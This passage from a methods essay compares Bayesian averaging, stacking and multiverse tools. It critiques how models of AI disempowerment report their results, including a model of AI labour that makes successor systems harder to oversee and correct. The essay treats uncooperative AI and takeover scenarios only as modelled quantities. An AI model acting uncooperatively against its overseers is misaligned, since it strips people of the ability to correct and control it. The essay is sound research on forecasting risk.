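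In one test, the data showed rain on eight of 22 days, including the last three. Of the 1,024 programs, 960 ran. Many treated the days as independent and predicted rain with a probability near 36%, while others took account of runs of wet and dry days. An equal-weight average gave 57%. The Bayesian average gave 79%, with nearly all the weight on one program. On a problem about opinion polls, one program again got essentially all the weight, and Domke saw little obvious benefit over equal weights. On a problem about the density of gold in a rod, the Bayesian average was clearly better than the equal-weight one, though almost all the weight went to three programs when there were 30 observations and to one when there were 150.

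One day's weather is weak evidence about whether 57% or 79% was the better forecast for rain, so scoring forecasts takes many outcomes. Rain would favour the 79% forecast by a factor of only 1.4, and a dry day would favour the 57% forecast by a factor of about 2.

Bhide, Domke and colleagues replaced the Bayesian weights with stacking. They had a language model write 250 candidate programs for each of three tasks: predicting US counties' expected annual losses from hurricanes, from inland floods and from wildfires. Each task used 20 counties for fitting and another 10 for testing.

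| Task | Largest Bayesian weight | Largest stacking weights | Test score, Bayesian | Test score, stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricanes | 100% | 76% and 24% | −5.983 | −5.999 |
| Inland floods | 100% | 59% and 41% | −370.340 | −370.340 |
| Wildfires | 99.8% | 67% and 33% | −177.922 | −177.897 |

The predictions were about equally good, although the weights were very different. For hurricanes, the program with all the Bayesian weight was not among the three with the most stacking weight. So near-certainty about one program did not visibly improve the predictions.

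Stacking tied with Bayesian weighting in Bhide and colleagues' comparison, though they did not use pure stacking, because they added a penalty for moving away from the Bayesian weights. For floods, the scores agree to three decimal places, which suggests that the two leading programs make nearly the same predictions. The 59–41 split would then be a poor measure of real uncertainty.

Both averages also did badly on floods and wildfires. A forecast that spread its probability evenly between zero and a trillion dollars for every county would score about −138 in total, better than either method on these two tasks. Changing the weights doesn't help much if no program on the list predicts well. Bhide and colleagues note that the mixture depends on the quality and diversity of the programs, and that they haven't shown the weights reflect the true uncertainty.

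### Model fit in a multiverse

*Boba* (Liu, Kale and colleagues, 2020) brought predictive scores into multiverse analysis. An analyst using the Boba tool writes the shared code once and marks where choices differ, and the software creates a script for every combination of choices. To measure how well each specification predicts, Boba splits the data into five parts and predicts each part after fitting the specification to the other four. A plot of the results shows well-fitting specifications in darker colours.

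Before drawing a conclusion in Boba, the analyst can either combine the specifications using stacking weights or drop all those below a chosen quality. Boba then closes the earlier views so that nobody can adjust the set of specifications after seeing the conclusion.

Liu and colleagues rebuilt the 1,728 specifications about hurricane names. Almost all the large estimates came from specifications that fitted badly. Some of these never predicted fewer than three deaths, although many storms in the data killed fewer. In the remaining specifications, feminine names still had a small estimated effect, but it was hard to distinguish from chance. Only three specifications in the whole set had estimates outside the range that contains 95% of the results when the names are shuffled.

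An analyst who drops specifications after seeing the results could set the cutoff to get a preferred answer. Liu and colleagues suggest registering the cutoff in advance.

Stacking a family like this requires scoring all the specifications on the same storms, including the deadly ones that some of them leave out of the fitting. The specifications also have to predict the same quantity, because probabilities for whole numbers, such as death counts, can't be compared directly with densities for a continuous quantity, such as the logarithm of deaths (Vehtari 2020, *Cross-validation FAQ*). Young's objection to weighting by fit, that it can favour the wrong controls, applies to stacking too.

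### Small samples and changed conditions

Stacking weights can be unstable when there is little data. Yao and colleagues found that their estimates of the left-out scores were poor with fewer than five observations per parameter. Stacking needs a fair number of outcomes even when the models have no parameters. In the example of A and B, if the true chance of the event is 60%, the stacked prediction after ten trials will be off by at least 20 percentage points about a third of the time. In the record of the four organisations, changing one failure to a success would lower the weight of the "irreversible" model from 80% to 50%.

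More data of the same kind would fix this, but it wouldn't help if conditions changed. Vehtari explains that such scores estimate future performance assuming that the present data are representative of future data. If the event in the example starts to occur in only 20% of trials, the stacked prediction will stay near 60% until enough new trials come in, and B alone would do better.

Researchers can make the test harder by leaving out larger pieces of data. In a psychology experiment, leaving out one trial tests whether a model can predict another trial by the same person. Leaving out everything from one person tests whether it can predict a new person. But if all the participants were university students, neither test shows how well the model predicts older people. Vehtari thinks a model that can't generalise within the range of the data won't generalise outside it either. Passing the test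 within that range is therefore necessary for predicting beyond it, but not sufficient.

In a 2021 paper, Yao and colleagues handle one kind of change by letting the weights depend on the circumstances. They applied this method to eight models of the 2016 US presidential race, with separate but related weights for each state. Because the race kept changing, they set the weights using only the most recent four weeks, then predicted the following week's polls. This did better than choosing one model or using the same weights everywhere, especially early in the year when there were few polls. If the mix of states in the polls changes, the weights for each state remain valid as long as the relationship between the models' inputs and the outcomes stays the same within each state.

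### Outcomes that nobody can score

The election study worked because new polls kept arriving. It scored the models on those polls, not on who won, because the election would have provided only one result. Stacking needs repeated outcomes of the kind the models are supposed to predict, and an event that has never happened provides none. Researchers could score models of disempowerment on related events, such as attempts to take back decisions from AI, but the resulting weights would be the best ones for predicting those events, not necessarily disempowerment.

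Stacking can't distinguish between two specifications that differ only about the coming decades, because both give the same probabilities to everything recorded so far. Any split of their combined weight gets the same score, even if one predicts disempowerment and the other rules it out.

More outcomes would help, but they would make the twelve cells almost irrelevant. Suppose we had a record of 1,000 societies like ours, 200 of which lost control of their institutions to AI. Each cell gives a definite yes or no, so stacking would give the seven cells that predict disempowerment a combined weight of 20%, and the other five 80%. The stacked prediction would then be 20%, which is just the share of societies that lost control. It would still be 20% if 1 cell or 11 predicted disempowerment.

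With only one society on record, the stacked prediction would be 100% if that society lost control and 0% if it didn't. With no societies on record, the sum in step 3 has no terms, so every set of weights does equally well and the prediction can be anything from 0% to 100%.

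## How should counts from models of AI disempowerment be read and reported?

Researchers publish models of AI disempowerment, and some report how often their models' runs end badly, although nobody can check these models against the outcome itself. One detailed example is a 2026 model from EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, of whether people will keep control of AI as AI does more of the work of building new AI.

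The model divides this AI labour into cooperative labour, which makes the next generation of systems easier to oversee and correct, and uncooperative labour, which makes them harder to oversee and correct. Each kind tends to produce successors like itself. Cooperative labour also produces some uncooperative labour by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage, while people and cooperative systems find and fix part of the problem. With every parameter at its central estimate, the uncooperative share of AI labour starts at 5% and settles at about 25%.

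EleutherAI then ran the model many times, each time with random values for seven parameters. A simulated world counts as ending well if its uncooperative share settles below 10%. That happened in 35% of the sampled worlds, so a headline could truthfully say that most simulated futures end badly.

### Are the sampled worlds anyone's belief?

Because the parameters came from random draws, the 35% is a probability for anyone who believes both the model and the distributions. But EleutherAI calls the distributions "crude" and chose them because they are simple and cover the estimated ranges broadly. It doesn't present them as a considered belief. It also suggests using broad distributions to represent disagreement about a parameter, which is different from stating what any one person thinks. And the model assumes that nobody changes policy or safety spending in response to what they see, so its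 results aren't all-things-considered forecasts.

The distribution for leakage from AI labour matters a great deal. The central estimate is 0.062, so about 6% of cooperative labour's effort to reproduce itself produces uncooperative labour instead. In 82% of the draws, leakage is between 0.006 and 0.22, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. In the other 18%, it is between 0.22 and 0.95. EleutherAI added this tail by hand to keep worlds where alignment is very hard "in play without letting them dominate".

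Under the model's equations, every world in the tail ends above the 10% line, even with the other parameters at the most favourable values in their ranges. Without the tail, the share of worlds that end well would therefore be 35/82, or about 43%.

The count also depends on how leakage is sampled across the main range. With the other parameters at their central values, the uncooperative share stays below 10% if leakage is under about 0.03, as it is in roughly 37% of the draws. If EleutherAI had sampled leakage evenly across the main range on a linear scale, only about 9% of draws would have been that low, and far fewer worlds would probably have ended well.

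Some parameters don't vary in the sample, including the rate at which developers fix the misbehaviour they know about. Multiplying this rate by six would keep the central path below 10%, and lowering it would lead to full takeover. By comparison, the random error from using 900 draws is small, at about three percentage points either way.

### What one observation changes

EleutherAI also calculated how one measurement would change the proportion of worlds that end well. The measurement is the rate of misbehaviour that developers observe at parity, when AI labour contributes as much as people do to building new AI. The proportion rises from 35% to 60% if that rate is at or below today's rate of about 2.5%, and falls to 29% if it is above. If the measurement is instead taken when AI labour has grown to five times the human contribution, the corresponding proportions are 79% and 22%.

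The weighted average of the 60% and 29% has to be 35%, so only about 19% of the sampled worlds give the reassuring reading at parity. These include a third of the worlds that end well and 12% of those that end badly. The reassuring reading is therefore 2.8 times as probable in a world that ends well as in one that ends badly.

A reader with a different starting credence can use that ratio. Someone who starts with 80% credence in a good ending moves to 92% after a low reading and 75% after a high one. Someone who starts at 10% moves to 24% or 8%. Both readers still rely on the sampling distribution, because it determines which kinds of good and bad worlds the ratio compares.

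EleutherAI warns that a low rate of observed misbehaviour should not be too reassuring. For every sampled world that ends well, there is one that ends badly, and the observed rates in the two never differ by more than two percentage points. A high rate can be more conclusive, since an observed rate of 20% means that the true rate is above 10%.

### Moving the danger line

EleutherAI set the 10% line "somewhat arbitrarily". Of the worlds that end above it, 12% settle between 10% and 20%. Moving the line to 20% would count those worlds as ending well and lower the bad share from 65% to about 57% (0.88 × 65%), without changing any parameter or equation.

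Changing the equations can move the share in the other direction. In an exploratory analysis, EleutherAI let leakage and self-propagation (how well uncooperative labour reproduces itself) fluctuate over time instead of staying constant. Fewer worlds end well under this change, because bad periods can do lasting damage that good periods don't undo.

| Change, made one at a time | Worlds that end well |
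|---|---|
| None | 35% |
| Danger line at 20% | 43% |
| No high-leakage tail | 43% |
| Moderate fluctuations | 25% to 29% |
| Large fluctuations | 20% to 27% |

In the last two rows, the lower figure is for fluctuations that include occasional extreme swings.

An assumption that the random draws barely test changes the result much more. The model treats all of today's observed misbehaviour as self-propagating, meaning it tends to reappear in successor systems. EleutherAI acknowledges that this isn't true today but expects it to become more true. If only a tenth of misbehaviour is self-propagating, the uncooperative pool ends up at around 1.5% of AI labour instead of 25%.

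In the equations, this is the same as dividing leakage by ten. The result, 0.0062, is at the bottom of the sampled range, and fewer than 1% of the draws are that low. So a reader who thinks this case is likely can learn very little from the 35%.

People may not be disempowered even in a world that ends badly by this count. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) considers people permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and permanently lack any realistic means of regaining it. A world where 12% of AI labour is uncooperative might meet neither condition. EleutherAI doesn't consider the model especially good for loss of control, so it counts worlds where that share exceeds 10% instead of counting takeovers. The 65% therefore can't serve as a probability of disempowerment, even for someone who accepts every distribution.

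### Three settings of the same equations

A unanimous result can be even less informative. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, models institutions that keep reacting to visible crises and hand more and more decisions to AI. Human capacity, C, is an institution's ability to question and change the AI's recommendations. From one year to the next it follows

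C(next year) = C × (1 − δD − αU)

where D is the share of decisions made without human deliberation, and U is 1 if the capacity goes unused that year and 0 otherwise. The constants δ and α set how fast delegation and disuse erode capacity. A second equation makes delegation increase as capacity falls or as crises attract more attention.

Sahoo tries three settings and reports when capacity falls below a threshold of irreversibility:

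| Setting | δ | α | Years until the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.03 | 0.02 | 40–50 |
| Baseline | 0.08 | 0.09 | 15–20 |
| Aggressive | 0.15 | 0.15 | 8–12 |

All three reach the threshold, so Sahoo infers that its existence does not depend on particular parameters. Sahoo thinks this result should give policymakers confidence in redesigning institutions even though the parameters are uncertain.

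The first equation already guarantees the agreement. The constants δ and α are positive, and D and U can't be negative, so the bracket is never greater than 1 and capacity can never grow. If some delegation always remains, capacity shrinks by at least a fixed percentage every year and eventually falls below any threshold above zero. At the conservative erosion rate, an institution that delegates only a tenth of its decisions and uses its capacity every year loses 0.3% of that capacity a year, and half is gone after 231 years, even if delegation never increases.

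The three runs show how long the decline takes under these equations, from 8 to 50 years. They couldn't have shown that the decline has no end point or that people recover. The equation makes every loss of capacity irreversible from the first year, long before the threshold.

Sahoo also states that the system has two stable outcomes, and that institutions with high initial capacity can keep delegation in check. But in the printed equation, capacity can hold steady only if delegation is zero and capacity never goes unused. Sahoo also reports a recovery under the full package of reforms, so that simulation must contain a source of growth that the equation lacks.

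Adding a source of growth to the model allows its settings to give different results, so agreement among them would be informative. Suppose institutions also train people, and each year this closes 5% of the gap between current and full capacity. Even if institutions delegate every decision and never use their capacity, it settles at 0.05 / (0.05 + δ + α) of the full level, which is 50% under the conservative setting, 23% under the baseline and 14% under the aggressive one. With a threshold at 30%, capacity stays above it under the conservative setting but falls below it under the other two.

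### Defining an end state

A model can also describe disempowerment without counting anything. In a report for the research organisation RAND, *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a choice whatever everyone else wants, and minimal if removing any one member would end that power. In a healthy democracy, many different coalitions can be decisive.

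Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are, and how many of their members are human. AI can erode human agency by replacing people in these coalitions, by joining them, or by deciding which options people get to choose from. The end state is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice.

Moon and Boudreaux head one of their key takeaways "A terminal state exists", meaning that the mathematics contains such a state. They attach no probability to reaching it, so the heading is not a forecast, and Boudreaux calls the state hypothetical in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026). A definition like this is still useful because researchers can use it to decide what to measure and to see whether a decision-making body is getting closer to that state.

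### What data could weight these models?

Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how wide the AI's authority is. Researchers could score models on how well they predict trends like these, or the share of work that people do, and weight the models by their scores. But a good score on an intermediate quantity supports a model's prediction of the final outcome only if the same part of the model determines both.

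Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, provide an unusually clear case, because they fitted their model to data and compared it with rivals. Human skill, H, runs from 0 to 1, and D is the share of tasks that people delegate. Skill changes at the rate

α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first term represents learning, which requires practice and some existing skill. The second represents forgetting, which grows with delegation. The constants α and β set the speeds of learning and forgetting, and the small number ε allows people to relearn a little even when they have almost no skill left. In a second equation, people delegate more when AI is more capable than they are. Together, the two equations produce a threshold. In simulations, once AI reaches about 85% of expert ability, human skill collapses and hardly recovers, even if people stop using AI.

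Park and colleagues compared their model with three simpler ones on average mathematics scores from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. The average fell from 500 in 2003 to 472 in 2022. All four models describe this decline fairly well, but the three simpler ones predict gradual losses and an eventual recovery if AI goes away.

The comparison used AIC, a score that rewards good fit and penalises extra parameters. The collapse model scored better than the logistic model by 1.7 points, the linear one by 4.4 and the exponential one by 4.6. Since each model has two fitted parameters, these differences can be used as a rough proxy for differences in marginal likelihood. With equal priors, the collapse model gets about 61% of the weight, the logistic model 26%, and the other two about 6–7% each.

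The 61% is not an estimate of the probability of irreversible collapse. Park and colleagues fitted the test scores using only the equation for skill and data on the spread of smartphones and mobile internet. The fit did not involve the equation for delegation or the capability of AI, and the threshold depends on both. A version of the model in which schools limit delegation could fit the past scores equally well and never produce a collapse.

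They also fitted the skill equation to 102 test scores from 15 countries, using internet access as a stand-in for delegation. At the fitted learning and forgetting rates, skill would settle at about 70% of its maximum if people delegated half of their tasks, but would fall below 1% if they delegated 90%. The outcome therefore depends on how far delegation goes, and the test scores don't help estimate that, though they do help a reader decide how much weight to give the equation. Suppose a reader gives it a weight of 61% and thinks that, if it is right, there is a 30% chance of delegation going far enough for a collapse. The contribution to the probability of collapse is then 0.61 × 0.3, or about 18%.

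More data of the same kind would not change this. In the 15-country comparison, the collapse model beat the best rival by 20 points on a similar measure, which corresponds to odds of about 22,000 to 1. Park and colleagues still write that the evidence supports the rates of skill loss but not the threshold, which they call a hypothesis. They want long-running studies that measure whether skill drops suddenly as AI improves and whether it returns when people stop using AI. Those results would give direct evidence on where the models disagree.

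Other indirect evidence has the same limitation. Sahoo reports that US federal spending on prevention and long-term planning, adjusted for inflation, fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and did not recover when the economy did. This fits a model in which institutions can't rebuild their capacity equally as well as one in which they can but choose not to fund it.

EleutherAI found support for its prediction that newer audits would find more misbehaviour in the same AI models. This result tests one part of the theory, but audits would show the same pattern in both the good and the bad sampled worlds, so it hardly helps to distinguish between them. Measuring how strongly misbehaviour passes from one generation of AI to the next would provide better evidence, since this differs between the two groups. EleutherAI recommends preserving old models and the conditions in which developers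 used them, so that later audits can estimate how much misbehaviour the earlier ones missed.

Scoring the forecasters instead of the models doesn't solve the problem either. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a review of a large tournament on existential risk, found no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-run questions and their beliefs about existential risk. Giving more weight to the most accurate short-run forecasters would therefore not have shown whether the high or low risk estimates were better.

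### Drawing bounds instead of counting

If nobody can defend a set of weights, a researcher can report bounds. A probability box shows the lowest and highest probabilities that any of the specifications gives for each year. Suppose three specifications give probabilities of disempowerment of 5%, 20% and 40% by 2060, and 30%, 60% and 85% by 2100. The box then runs from 5% to 40% in 2060 and from 30% to 85% in 2100. Over all years, the bounds form two rising curves, and the box is the area between them.

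On a chart with one curve per specification, showing the probability of disempowerment by each date, reading up from a date gives the range of probabilities for that date. Reading across from 50% gives the range of dates by which disempowerment becomes as likely as not. Adding duplicates or specifications whose curves fall between the outermost ones wouldn't change either range. But a single far-fetched specification can greatly widen them, so someone still has to decide which specifications belong in the set.

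Milliways, the tool for exploring multiverse analyses, lets each reader make that decision. Sarma, Hwang and colleagues describe its display in *Milliways*. Every specification has its own row, where filled cells show which options it uses and a curve beside them shows the statistical uncertainty in its result. Other panels show the analysis code and the data, so a reader can check what an option does.

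Readers can exclude an option they find unjustified, which removes every specification that uses it. If they think two options are equally good, or can't tell which is better, they can link them. Milliways then merges the matching rows and draws a probability box from the outer edges of their curves. Readers can also sort the rows by a particular choice to see whether the results change with it.

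Sarma and colleagues tested the tool with only five researchers, all already familiar with multiverse analysis, so we don't know how well it would work for a wider public. The tool also keeps a histogram of the individual estimates above the rows, which makes the range easy to see, but a reader can still mistake the tallest bar for the most probable result.

Each of the twelve cells gives a definite answer, so the box runs from 0% to 100%. It shrinks only if a reader excludes every cell that predicts disempowerment or every cell that doesn't. The box adds little to the table in this example, but it would be more useful for a model that gives probabilities or dates.

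### A report for the twelve-cell model

Some recent work already distinguishes a model's numbers from anyone's beliefs. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models pauses in AI development, and its inputs include a 75% probability of catastrophe if development continues at full speed. It states that these inputs describe a scenario and are not estimates of catastrophe risk. It also gives the source of the 75% and says that results for 25% will follow.

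In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project distinguishes a model's output from the forecasters' all-things-considered views, which can also reflect doubts about the model and evidence it omits. In *AI Futures Model* (2025), the project acknowledges that deciding which models to use and how far to trust them takes judgement.

EleutherAI also publishes much of what a careful reader needs. It names David Johnston as the main author and explains that AI systems gathered most of the evidence while people made the final judgements about parameters. It lists the model's limitations and the single changes that would rescue the central path, and provides an interactive version where readers can enter their own numbers. It doesn't give a probability that the model is wrong in a way that matters, or the credence of anyone who worked on it.

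These details are easily lost in a summary. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, a shorter introduction to the same model, displays the 25% in large type and refers readers to the full post for the caveats. The most important caveats should therefore be short enough to quote with the number.

The following example report on the invented model of competitive delegation uses the experts' ranges given earlier and treats the three assumptions as independent.

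| Item | What the researcher reports |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Disempowerment, with the exact loss of influence that counts and how long it must last |
| Who chose the options | The researcher chose the three questions and seven options by hand, and nobody else reviewed them |
| What every cell shares | The same theory of competition, equations and code |
| Choices that flip the result | Disempowerment always follows if competition is strong and delegation irreversible, and never if competition is weak and delegation reversible. Otherwise it follows unless the need for human work is permanent |
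| Range over stated weights | 40% to 93%, using the experts' lowest and highest probabilities for each assumption |
| Catch-all | 30%, which widens the range to between 28% and 95% |
| Credence, if wanted | 61%, signed by the researcher |

With 30% on the catch-all, the range runs from 0.7 × 40%, or 28%, to 0.7 × 93% + 30%, or 95%. The 30% is also a judgement, and the report should give the reason for it.

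To reach a credence, the researcher in this example also assigns probabilities of 0.75 to strong competition, 0.55 to irreversible delegation and 0.4 to a permanent need for human work. Under the model, these make the probability of disempowerment 70%. The researcher gives the model a 0.7 chance of being right and puts disempowerment at 40% if it is wrong, so the final credence is 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 40%, or 61%. A critic who would change only the probability of irreversible delegation, to 0.3, can recalculate the credence as 53%.

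The share of 7 in 12 can stay with the full table, where readers can see which cells it counts. In the abstract, the researcher could replace "most specifications yield human disempowerment" with something like "In our model, disempowerment always follows when competition is strong and delegation is irreversible. If the model is right, the probability of disempowerment is between 40% and 93% under experts' assumptions. We think there is a 30% chance that the model is wrong."
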